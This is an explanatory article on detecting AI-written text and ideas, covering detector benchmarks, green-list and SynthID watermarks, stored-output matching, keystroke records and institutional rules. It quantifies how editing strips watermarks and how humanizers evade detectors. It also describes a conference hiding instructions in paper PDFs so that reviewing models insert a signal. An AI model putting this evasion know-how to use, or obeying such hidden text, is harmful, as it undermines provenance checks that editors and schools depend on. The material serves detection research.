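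Most of the fall came when the prompt began to include each item's content. Given only themes, AI produced a rough match for 83% of the items, but IdeaLens still flagged 86% of those versions, presumably because AI had filled in the specifics. Someone who tells a chatbot "write about how the bridge closure affects families" has supplied only a theme, and by this measure the resulting ideas are mostly AI's.

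The last row is a rather artificial case, since few people give AI a complete outline and forbid it to add anything. The peer reviews that AI wrote from a human reviewer's key points are more realistic. IdeaLens gave these an average AI probability of 68.5%, compared with 77.1% for reviews that AI wrote from the paper alone and 4.1% for polished human reviews. An editor who cares mainly about the reviewer's judgements might find the score for these reviews too harsh.

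Across 12 collections in which AI had polished, rewritten or written up a person's content, IdeaLens flagged an average of 5.3% of texts, while Pangram 4, a prose detector, flagged 56.2%. If IdeaLens's low rate holds up outside the benchmarks, it would be much more useful to a school that allows AI polishing but wants students to have their own ideas.

### Other outlines and other writers

TwiceTold covers one genre, one AI model and one level of outline detail. In principle, a more detailed outline should leave more evidence in the text, but writing a longer text from the same outline should not. Nobody has published a test with human writers that varies the length of either the outline or the text.

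Short texts are harder to detect even when AI wrote every word. On the passages from Jabarian and Imas's Chicago test, IdeaLens detected 97.5% of the AI texts of at least 500 words but only 76.5% of the shorter ones. The footbridge letter's four sentences barely form an outline.

A bigger concern is that IdeaLens misses more stories by newer AI models. It caught 97% of the stories by five older models. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave 250 story prompts to models released after they had collected their training pages, it caught 78.5% of the stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra and about 51% by both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. AI supplied all of the ideas and words in these stories, so IdeaLens would probably miss at least as large a share of the stories that people write from the same models' outlines. Some prose detectors have the same problem. ProseLens caught only 41%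 of the stories by Opus 5 and 17% of those by Fable 5.1, though Pangram 4 still flagged at least 99% of each model's stories.

A writer can also change the plan. The TwiceTold writers were instructed not to, but the stories that IdeaLens missed still generally had new events or details of an invented world, and 12 of the 16 had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction. A student without that instruction might drop two of a chatbot's five points, merge two more and add one from a lecture. It would then be unclear which of IdeaLens's two labels was correct, and Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't suit ideas that a person and a model developed together.

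Some people also think of the same things a model would. Rajendhran and colleagues analysed about 90,000 outline items to find out what IdeaLens responds to. The items it scored as AI tended to contain details that would fit any similar subject, or figures and methods that sound precise but nobody could use. Their claims also went further than the evidence supported, and they left out drawbacks. People more often cited a source that a reader could look up, or admitted a problem. For example, one AI review praised a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", while a person reviewing a camera complained that a tripod blocked its battery hatch.

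Many people write the first way without help, especially when they have to produce an essay on a subject they don't care about. The evidence on false positives is reassuring so far. IdeaLens flagged 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, or 2.2% with separate thresholds for each format, but it flagged 4.8% of the human texts in one mixed collection of academic, news and web writing. None of these tests focused on conventional essays, where we would expect the most false positives.

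Finally, IdeaLens uses another AI model to extract the outline, and that model doesn't produce the same outline every time. Rajendhran and colleagues repeated the extraction five times for 200 randomly chosen documents from outside the training collection, and the verdict stayed the same for 94% of them. For another 200 documents with scores near the threshold, it stayed the same for only 52.5%. A student with a borderline essay could be flagged or cleared depending on the run. Averaging several extractions would probably help, but the researchers didn't test this.

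### Comparing a review with what AI would say

In peer review, a detector that looks for AI-generated ideas can also use the paper under review. You can ask several AI models to review the same paper, then check whether a suspicious review makes the same points as theirs.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector that compares the claims in a peer review with those in AI reviews of the same paper. They collected 3,065 human reviews of 800 machine-learning papers from 2021 and 2022. Four AI models refined these reviews and wrote complete reviews of their own. The detector classifies a review by comparing it with three AI reviews that give the paper the same score. A language model splits each review into separate claims, and the detector keeps only judgements, suggestions and questions, because any reviewer would summarise the paper in much the same way.

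For each claim in the review, the software finds the most similar claim in the AI reviews, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It then averages these similarity scores. In the test data, this average was typically about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for human reviews, whether or not AI had refined them. Different AI models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones. The final classifier combines this average with four other measures of the claims and four of the wording, including perplexity.

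Sem-Detect identified 91% of the AI reviews and 92% of the AI-refined ones. It labeled less than 1% of human reviews and less than 3.5% of refined reviews as AI. Its main mistake was labeling 35% of the unaided human reviews as refined, which would matter only to a conference that bans AI polishing.

In *CoCoNUTS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled 315,535 reviews and labeled them only by who supplied their content. A human review that AI had polished or translated still counted as "Human", an AI review that a second model had paraphrased still counted as "AI", and a human review to which AI had added new criticisms counted as "Mix". Their detector, CoCoDet, receives only the review. It was trained to predict these three labels and also to identify who supplied the content and which family of models supplied the style, so that it would separate content from style.

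| | Sem-Detect | CoCoDet |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The review and three AI reviews of the same paper | The review alone |
| Label for a polished human review | Refined | Human |
| Label for a human review with added AI points | None | Mix |
| Macro-F1 on its own test | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| AI models behind the test reviews | The same as in training | The same as in training |

CoCoDet was tested on different reviews with different labels, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better detector. Its test reviews were a random tenth of the collection, so versions of the same human review could have ended up in both the training and the test data. CoCoDet also uses the full wording of each review, and may have learned to recognise traces of each editing procedure instead of the source of the criticisms.

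When Duarte and colleagues tested Sem-Detect on reviews written with new AI models and new prompts, the share of AI reviews it caught fell from 91% to 65%. Of the reviews it labeled "AI", 96% were still AI reviews, so it mostly failed by missing AI reviews.

In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) then built a much harder test, with more varied ways of producing AI and refined reviews. On the machine-learning part of it, Sem-Detect's macro-F1 was 0.34, about the same as guessing among three equally common labels. Their new detector, PeerReveal, uses a neural network to compare the individual claims instead of reducing them to averages. With the same training data as Sem-Detect, it scored 0.48. After they trained it on more subjects and on reviews designed to be difficult, it scored 0.82 on the full test, which also covered the life and social sciences. It caught 91% of the AI reviews and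 labeled 1.7% of the human reviews and 8.4% of the refined ones as AI.

These differences affect estimates of how common AI reviewing is. On reviews from about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, EditLens classified 24% as AI-generated and Sem-Detect classified 5%. Nobody knows the true figure. Some of the gap may come from reviews in which AI wrote up the reviewer's own judgements, but Sem-Detect also misses many reviews by unfamiliar models, so 5% is probably too low.

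All three detectors also rely on people having more original ideas than AI. Duarte and colleagues point out that future models could produce criticisms as novel as an expert's.

None of these collections includes the equivalent of version 5, a review that someone wrote by hand from a chatbot's list of weaknesses. Its claims would resemble those in the AI reviews, but its wording would look human. Sem-Detect and PeerReveal were not trained on that combination, so it is hard to predict how they would label it. A single label would also be too crude for a review if the reviewer took one of its five objections from a chatbot and thought of the rest. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes attributing each insight in a review to a person, to AI or to both, based on how it relates to the paper and to the rest of the review. An editor could then ask the reviewer about a particular objection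 instead of the whole review.

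## Evidence from outside the finished text

An editor can gather evidence that a review doesn't contain by asking the reviewer to explain an objection. The company whose AI wrote the words may have watermarked them or kept a copy, and the writer may have drafts, a typing record or a chat log. Most of this evidence concerns who produced the words, so it is much more useful for identifying an edited AI draft than a letter that someone wrote by hand from a chatbot's plan.

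### The green-list watermark

A watermark is in the text, but nobody can check for it reliably without the secret key. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple version. Before the model picks each token, the software randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the green tokens' scores. If "shut" is green and "closed" is red, the model becomes a little more likely to write "the footbridge shut in March". Where only one word fits, the change makes almost no difference.

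Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The score z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 70% of the tokens are green. Then z = (140 − 100) / √50, or 5.7. A threshold of 4 wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

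If the parent replaces half of the tokens at random, about half of the replacements will be green by luck. The expected green count falls to 120 and z falls to 2.8. With a threshold of 4, the chance of detection drops from about 96% to about 10%.

That calculation assumes fixed lists. In many schemes the lists depend on the preceding tokens, so each replacement also spoils the signal in the tokens that follow. The table gives the expected z for the same 200 tokens.

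| What the parent does | Fixed lists | Lists depend on the previous token | Lists depend on the previous four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the draft alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Replaces a random tenth of the tokens | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Replaces a random half | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Rewrites the second half and keeps the first | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Writes a new text from an AI outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

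Scattered edits weaken a watermark far more than the same amount of editing in one place. After the parent rewrites the second half, testing the first half alone still gives a z-score of 4. Fixed lists survive editing best, but they are easier for an outsider to work out.

A filled gap is usually too short for this test. The AI sentence in version 4 of the footbridge letter has 14 tokens, counting each word as one, so z would be only 3.7 even if all of them were green. The surrounding text also limits the model's choice of words, which weakens the watermark. In version 5, the parent chose every word, so the letter has no watermark even if the chatbot's plan had one.

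### Which models have a text watermark now

In late 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reported that Google watermarked text and that OpenAI had developed a method but not adopted it. It found no text watermark at Anthropic. On 2 August 2026, the EU began requiring AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and the situation changed quickly.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks in early December 2026, including older ones such as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a more limited system on 5 October. Google's position is less clear. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread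 on Google's developer forum, one person first replied that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then corrected this after checking with the team.

| Company | Text with a watermark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from the 19 listed models, worldwide | Organisations in a private preview, such as regulators, media and educational bodies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, phased in from October 2026; API text if the customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
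| Google | Gemini's consumer products since 2024; API text, according to the forum | No public tool for text |

A student in Ohio will therefore normally get text without a watermark from ChatGPT and watermarked text from Claude. Each company has its own watermark key, so a teacher would need access to several detectors to check one essay. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

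### What a found watermark means

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament. The model samples several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. In every round, each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, computed from the key and the preceding tokens, and a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0. The detector recalculates these numbers for a text's tokens. They average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

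The mark attaches to any words the model chose, including those it chose while polishing a human draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press office could mark its own release by asking Claude to tidy it up. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that correcting grammar and punctuation may change too few words for the mark to be detected, while a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. The company acknowledges that its test can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A mark detected in the footbridge letter would be consistent with versions 3, 6, 7 and 8, although the parent supplied the ideas in two of them.

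The false positive rate for a watermark also applies only to text that has no mark at all. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that few error rates have been published for human text that a model has edited, which is only partly marked. Google's released detector has a third result, "uncertain", for scores between marked and unmarked.

### How often the test works

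Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on answers from two models with downloadable weights. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 39% of answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used the simplest form of the detector and the setting that in theory leaves each response's quality unchanged, so Claude's or Gemini's own system may be more sensitive. Pangram and GPTZero do much better on unedited AI text and don't need a watermark key.

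OpenAI's method, textGrain, has better figures, but they are the company's own. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain detected about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, again with a target of 1% false positives. It did considerably worse on mathematics, where the wording can vary less.

The drop to 17% is steeper than it would be if changing a quarter of the words removed only a quarter of the signal. Under the bell-curve model, that loss would lower an 80% detection rate to about 52% and a 95% rate to about 74%. A likely explanation is that each change also disturbed the mark in neighbouring words, as in the table above. Anthropic expects some of its mark to survive light editing and none to survive a complete rewrite, but has published no comparable percentages.

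Watermarks also have a theoretical limit. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, start from the result that no strong watermark can withstand a determined person who keeps adapting their rewriting. The EU rule partly allows for this by requiring robustness only as far as is technically feasible. But most people who edit a draft aren't trying to remove a watermark, so the 17% is probably the more relevant problem for a school.

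### Estimating the watermarked share

A green-list count can't be used to determine how much of a mixed text a model wrote, even with unlimited text. If 60% of the tokens are green, the model could have written all of them with a weak preference for green, or half of them with a stronger preference that makes 70% of its tokens green.

*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) proves that the share cannot be determined in this case, because each token provides only a yes or a no. It also proves that the share can be determined for some other watermarks, which score each token on a continuous scale. The scores of human tokens spread evenly over the scale and those of marked tokens bunch towards one end, so the shape of the combined distribution gives information about the share beyond what its average gives.

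That method still needs a good model of how marked tokens score, which is hard to obtain when the subject or style changes. The share also doesn't measure importance. In the study's example, 10% of a text could matter a great deal in one setting and very little in another. If the parent's only AI sentence were the one accusing the council of negligence, the newspaper's lawyer would still be concerned, despite the low percentage.

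### Checking a company's watermark without its key

Outsiders have so far been able to confirm little about these watermarking systems. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark by its effect on word choice. He asked a model to write a sentence containing a long number and ending with a random choice from plums, limes, dates and kiwis, and changed only the number's last digit. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the same digit should push the model towards the same fruit however the sentence begins.

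In September 2026, the average probability of the favoured fruit varied by 0.57 between digits on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked. It varied by 0.12 on Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.07 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which were then unmarked. By November, Anthropic had added both to its list of marked models. The figure for Sonnet 5 had risen to 0.47, and its pattern across digits was much like Fable 5.1's, but the figure for Haiku 4.5 had hardly changed.

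The rise on Sonnet 5 is good evidence of a shared watermark, but not proof. An open model with no watermark showed a shift as large as Fable's in the same test, and Fable had refused many of the requests, more often for some digits than others. Desyatirikov's planned verdict on Fable was therefore "inconclusive". Even a clear result would have shown only that the model had a watermark, so a student who disputes a match on one essay would still depend on the company that made the detector.

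### A watermark in the assignment

Someone who sets a task can sometimes plant a mark in AI-generated responses without help from an AI company. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes how the machine-learning conference ICML did this in 2026. The organisers hid instructions in white text in the PDFs of submitted papers. A model given the PDF could follow the instructions and put a prearranged signal in its review. The organisers could then look for the signal while limiting the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews.

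That is a stricter guarantee than a false positive rate for each review. At 75,000 reviews, roughly the number at another large conference in 2025, a rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations. A positive result is good evidence that a model was given the paper and wrote at least some of the review. But the method misses reviewers who edit out the signal or who write the review themselves from a chatbot's list of weaknesses.

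### Matching against stored outputs

An AI company could also keep its models' outputs and search them for a disputed text. To allow for editing, the search would compare meaning, using embeddings, as well as exact phrases. The parent's edits to version 7 removed "lifeline" but kept the main points in the same order, so the search might still find the stored draft after a watermark test failed.

Such a search could even work for outline-based writing, because the chatbot's plan would be in the store. But many plans resemble one another, so the search could return false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrelated stored output has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching the letter. A search of a billion outputs would return about ten false matches on average. A search of the 200 outputs in the parent's own account would have about a 2 in a million chance of returning any. A match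 is therefore far more convincing if the company knows whose account to search, but that kind of search also intrudes most on the writer's privacy.

A match on wording may not show who had the ideas either. If the parent had pasted in a finished draft and asked for polishing, the stored output would still closely match the published letter. To find out, somebody would have to read the parent's side of the conversation, and people tell chatbots private things about their health, money and families. Keeping only numerical fingerprints would expose less, but it would also remove the context the editor needs.

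According to mvidmar, a Substack newsletter, the second draft of the EU's code of practice called for central logging or fingerprinting alongside watermarks and metadata. Anthropic's page describes only watermarks and signed metadata for files. A search of these records would miss conversations that a company had deleted or never stored, and models that people run on their own computers, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a writer worked without AI.

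### Drafts, keystrokes, chat logs and questions

Process evidence is any record of how a text came about. The table shows what a genuine and complete record could contain.

| Evidence | Edited AI draft | Gap-filled text | Prose from an AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and revision history | A long passage that appears all at once, then the person's edits | One finished sentence or paragraph that appears all at once | Sentences that grow and change as in unaided writing |
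| Keystroke record | A paste or steady copying, then revision | A short paste, or too little typing to analyse | Ordinary composing |
| Chat log | The request and the original draft | The request and the missing passage | The plan |
| Oral account | How well the writer understands the text and the changes | Whether the writer can support the added claim | Whether the writer can defend the argument |

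A revision history is most useful for detecting an edited AI draft, because it can preserve the text from before the edits. A block of text that appears all at once can still have an innocent explanation. The parent might have written the letter in a notes app on the bus and pasted it into an email at home. An earlier draft in the notes app would help settle the matter, if the parent had kept it.

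Keystroke records are more detailed. People compose in bursts, which end when they pause or go back to revise. Researchers often use a pause of around two seconds to separate getting words down from planning what to write. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Crossley and colleagues distinguished composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. Transcribers typed in long, straight runs with short pauses and few revisions.

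If 50 students in a group of 1,000 copied out an AI draft, and the method missed 1% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about one flag in six would be false. The 99% figure is also for copying, so it doesn't apply when a student types out an AI draft and then rewrites half of it, which produces a mixture of both patterns.

Some products can also simulate the typing record of a whole writing session, including mistakes and corrections (Constantin, 2026, *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*). Grammarly lets teachers check a document's history, but it also sells tools that generate and "humanise" text. The head of education at its parent company called the race between detection and evasion "a dead end". A record from a supervised room is harder to fake than a file from a student's laptop.

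### Why a genuine typing record is not enough

Suppose the record is authentic and the parent composed every sentence of version 5, with the chatbot's four points on a phone next to the keyboard. The software accurately recorded the parent typing "late and annoyed", deleting it and typing "late and cross", but it recorded nothing about the phone. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) makes the general point that typing data can show that someone typed, but not where the content came from.

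If the parent had thought of the same four points alone and written them on an envelope, they would have glanced at the envelope instead of the phone, and paused and revised in much the same way. If the source of the plan affects the typing only through the plan itself, then by the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the text and keystrokes together could tell AI plans from human ones better than the best test of the plans themselves.

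The condition might not hold exactly. Someone who has just worked out an argument may have half-formed sentences in mind, and so type more fluently than someone who has just read it. But a writer who planned the letter a week earlier would also have lost some of that fluency. A screen recording wouldn't show what was on the phone, and even a video of the room wouldn't reveal a plan the parent had memorised beforehand.

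A chat log is the best evidence here, because it can contain both the plan and the request that led to it. An editor could see whether the parent or the chatbot mentioned the taxis first. For Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed, a log could show which suggestions he rejected and whether his first message contained the argument. But the writer usually decides what to hand over, and a complete log of one conversation doesn't show whether the writer also used another chatbot. A writer who never used AI has no log to produce.

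Asking the writer about the work requires no stored records. The newspaper's editor could ask why the letter compares a bridge with taxis, where the costs came from, and what the parent left out. Vague answers would be a reason to look further. Good answers would show that the parent understands the argument now, but someone could gain that understanding by studying a chatbot's plan. An honest writer could also do badly because of nervousness, a poor memory or limited English. To find out how often this happens, an interviewer has to try the same questions on people whose writing process is already known, just as a detector has to be tested on text whose origin is known.

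### The cost to honest writers

Most people who have to keep these records will have done nothing wrong. If 5% of 1,000 students submit AI drafts, recording everyone's keystrokes means monitoring 950 honest students to investigate 50. The records include sentences that people deleted, when they work and how often they stop. Some writers would change how they write if they knew a teacher might replay the recording.

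The burden also falls more heavily on some students than others. A student who drafts on paper, dictates, shares a computer or uses assistive software may have an unusual record or none. If a school treats a missing record as suspicious, it punishes these students for how they work, while someone with a simulated record passes. Interviews are less intrusive, but interviewing 1,000 students for fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours. A school would probably interview only a few, and it could choose them unfairly too.

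Schools can avoid most of the surveillance by letting writers keep their own drafts and logs and show them only in a dispute. An honest student whose work is wrongly flagged can then choose to share two drafts instead of every keystroke. Because the school sees only what the student selects, the records are better at supporting a specific claim ("I wrote this paragraph before I asked for any help") than at ruling out AI altogether.

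## Setting a rule and deciding a case

Saved drafts might show that a student wrote every paragraph before asking a chatbot to improve the English. These drafts would clear the student under some rules but prove a violation under others. Most rules about AI writing resemble one of the four below, and enforcing each would require detecting something different.

| Rule | What would have to be detected | The problem for a prose detector |
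|---|---|---|
| No AI | Any AI contribution, however small | Light edits and AI outlines leave few traces |
| Polishing only | AI content, as opposed to AI wording | Polished human drafts can look like AI drafts |
| Human ideas | Who thought of the claims and their order | Wording is poor evidence of who had the ideas |
| Disclosure | A gap between what the writer declared and what happened | The kind of AI use matters, as well as whether there was any |

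A ban on AI is the easiest rule to state. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* cites the ICML conference's 2025 reviewer instructions as an example. Under a ban, organisers can act on Pangram's "Mixed" label as well as its "AI" label, which helps them catch edited AI drafts. But Pangram labeled 75% of the polished reviews "Human", so most reviewers who broke the ban by polishing with AI would go unnoticed. Rounak Saha and colleagues consider those violations minor. They also warn that a ban mostly catches careless people and gives everyone else a reason to hide their AI use better.

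In 2026, ICML enforced a ban on AI use by hiding signals in submitted papers, not by judging the style of reviews. The signals appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and the conference then rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

Rules that allow AI only for polishing are also common. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let its 2025 reviewers use AI for "paraphrasing, grammatical checks and proof-reading", but not for a review's content. According to Rounak Saha and colleagues, the publisher Taylor & Francis has a similar policy. Reviewers know which points came from a chatbot, but a finished review contains no record of this. An institution could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring people to keep their unpolished drafts. Anyone could then compare the draft with the final version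 instead of inferring what the draft said.

Rajendhran and colleagues say that new policies, such as those of the publisher Springer Nature and the conference ICLR 2027, increasingly depend on who came up with the ideas. Such a rule would allow version 6 of the footbridge letter, which AI wrote from the parent's notes, and forbid version 5, which the parent wrote from a chatbot's plan. Many teachers would agree with both decisions, but version 5 is harder to detect.

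Under a disclosure rule, the writer makes a specific claim that somebody can check. But the rule works only if writers lose little by being honest. If a teacher gives lower marks to every essay that declares AI help, students will soon stop declaring it.

### The EU's "standard editing" exception

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI output to be marked. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the requirement's start date as 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the July amendment that set the later date. Both dates have now passed.

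Under the European Commission's final guidelines (2026), companies must mark AI output unless the system only assists with standard editing, doesn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning, or is used for certain law-enforcement purposes. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that standard editing includes correcting spelling and grammar. The draft guidelines of May 2026 did require companies to mark translations and summaries, according to the law firm Covington.

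So a mark doesn't prove that a writer broke a school's or conference's rule. If a reviewer writes in Japanese and has AI translate the review into English, the translation would probably carry a mark. Rounak Saha and colleagues think a rule that allows AI only for polishing should still permit this translation if the technical content stays the same. The guidelines also count text that mixes human and AI writing as synthetic, but they exclude very short outputs such as single words.

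The duty to mark AI text falls on the AI company. A separate part of Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if somebody has reviewed the substance and an editor takes responsibility for publishing it, though the European Commission says that a spell-check isn't enough. A newspaper could therefore check the facts in an AI-written letter about a footbridge and print it without a label, but it would still have to decide whether it should.

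### One class and two sets of error rates

In a hypothetical class, students submit 1,000 essays under a rule that allows AI only for polishing. They wrote 600 unaided and polished 300 with AI as the rule allows. The remaining 100 are AI drafts that students put through a humanizer.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, 64.4% of the abstracts that AI had refined, and 1.5% of the humanized AI versions. At those rates, Pangram would flag about 193 permitted essays and 1 or 2 forbidden ones.

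An essay picked at random from this class has a 10% chance of being an AI draft. That chance falls to less than 1% if Pangram flags the essay and rises to about 12% if it doesn't, so a flag would be evidence in the student's favour.

The peer-review study gives a very different picture, whether or not a "Mixed" label counts as a flag:

| Source of the rates | What counts as a flag | Unaided essays flagged (of 600) | Polished essays flagged (of 300) | Humanized AI drafts flagged (of 100) | Share of flags that are right |
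|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | A score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 193 | 1 or 2 | Under 1% |
| Peer-review study | "AI" | 0 | 9 | 45 | 83% |
| Peer-review study | "AI" or "Mixed" | 0 | 76 | 93 | 55% |

These rows are only illustrations. The humanized texts in the first row include abstracts that AI had only refined, and the peer-review rates for polished and humanized reviews come from different parts of that study. But no small correction would make the rows agree. A school that believed the first row would ignore every flag, while one that believed the second might reasonably look into all of them. Even in the second row, about one in six flagged students would have followed the rule.

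A school can't tell from published results which row it resembles, so it needs a local test. Teachers could take essays that students wrote for the same course before ChatGPT and polish some of them with the tools and prompts students use now. They would also need AI drafts of the actual assignment, some of them humanized. They should decide what counts as a flag before scoring anything, then report each group separately, because an average over all the essays would hide the 193 students in the first row. Karr and colleagues add that schools must follow privacy law before sending students' work to an outside company.

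A small test can miss a high error rate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). No flags among 300 polished essays would suggest a rate below about 1%, but with only 30 essays that limit rises to about 10%. The school would also have to repeat the test when the detector is updated or students switch to a new chatbot.

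### The NeurIPS rejections

In June 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 submissions to its Position Paper Track, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its limit on using AI to write papers. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Authors could use AI in their research, but when writing the paper they could use it "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and they had to declare how they had used it.

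The track's chairs used Pangram 3.3.2, which splits a paper into windows and reports the share of windows that it flags. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. A window that long can get flagged when AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, and only 2.2% of the papers then scored 100%. The shorter windows also miss more AI-written text. Ten papers that ChatGPT had written all scored 100% with the usual windows, but with the shorter ones they all scored at least 70% and none reached 100%.

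The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

| Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Reject | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone, with at least one above 80%, or had another paper rejected | Reject | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Reject | 22 |
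| 80% to 90% | None | Ask for evidence | 123 |

For the last 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to share a version history with a draft from before they used AI, the version just after AI's biggest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance. The request is sensible because the history shows whether AI did more than polish the text, which is what a polishing-only rule prohibits. But the 178 rejected papers normally had no appeal, even though a version history would have been just as informative for them.

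A high score is hard to reconcile with a declaration that nobody used AI, so it makes some sense to require less further evidence when an author has made one. But an author who truthfully declared no AI use could lose a paper at a score of 50%, while one who admitted to polishing with AI was safe up to 80%.

To check for false positives, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference with similar papers held before ChatGPT's release. None reached 50%. This is good evidence that papers written without AI were fairly safe, but little evidence about papers with permitted polishing. To test those, the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words in various permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of them. However, a true false positive rate as high as 26% could still produce no flags in ten passages.

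### When errors come in groups

The main protection for an honest author at NeurIPS was that many windows had to be flagged. This protection is weaker if an error by Pangram in one window makes errors in the others more likely.

Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows, and Pangram wrongly flags 3% of them on average, about its rate for polished peer reviews. If the errors are independent, the chance that Pangram flags at least half of the windows is about 1 in 12 billion. Now suppose that Pangram wrongly flags 60% of windows from one author in 20, because of the author's style or polishing model, and none from the other authors. The average is still 3% per window, but more than 4% of polished papers would have at least half of their windows flagged, and about 1 in 400 would have at least 80% flagged.

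The second set of numbers is invented. Rounak Saha and colleagues can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because most of their reviews fit in a single window. They think their 3% rate doesn't necessarily contradict the NeurIPS decisions, but they warn against applying it to whole papers in either direction. They found variation between polishing models, which is some reason to expect grouped errors, since an author probably uses one chatbot for the whole paper.

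Errors can also cluster by author. If Pangram misclassifies an author's style in one paper, it will probably do so again in that author's next submission, so a second high score is weaker confirmation than it appears. NeurIPS rejected 79 papers partly because of their authors' other submissions.

### What a clean result is worth

Now suppose an instructor requires students to come up with their own ideas. Of 1,000 students, 200 wrote their essays by hand from an AI outline and 800 wrote theirs without AI. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the handwritten stories in TwiceTold and has an average false positive rate of 0.3%. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the same stories at a threshold that Rajendhran and colleagues set to allow 1% false positives.

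| Result | Students with an AI outline | Students without | Chance that a student with this result used an AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag from Pangram | 184 | 798 | 19% |
| No flag from IdeaLens | 64 | 792 | 7.5% |
| Flag from IdeaLens | 136 | 8 | 94% |

Before any test, each student had a 20% chance of having used an AI outline. A clean result from Pangram lowers that only to about 19%, so it is almost no evidence of original thinking. A clean result from IdeaLens is more informative, but 64 of the 200 students who broke the rule would still get one.

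The 94% figure needs the most care because it looks strong enough to act on. The detection rate behind it comes from only 50 stories, but that uncertainty hardly changes the result. The false positive rate matters much more, and the researchers set it at 1% using web pages rather than measuring it on student essays. IdeaLens flagged 4.8% of human texts in one mixed collection, and at that rate only 78% of its flags in this class would be right. If just 2% of the students had used AI outlines, only 22% of flags would be right at the same false positive rate.

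Rajendhran and colleagues say that nobody should treat a prediction from IdeaLens as conclusive evidence on its own. An instructor could still use a flag to choose which claims to ask a student about.

### Writers who say a detector got it wrong

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client hired somebody else, but told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit. No outsider can confirm how McGraw wrote the sample, which is the usual difficulty with these cases. She has since stopped using the dash she learned to use in journalism school, and she sometimes leaves out commas so that her work looks more human.

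Several detectors may agree on a wrong result because they learned from similar texts and make the same mistakes. Disagreement between detectors doesn't prove that the writer avoided AI, either. Karr and colleagues found almost no relation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for humanized text, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.19 for the two periods.

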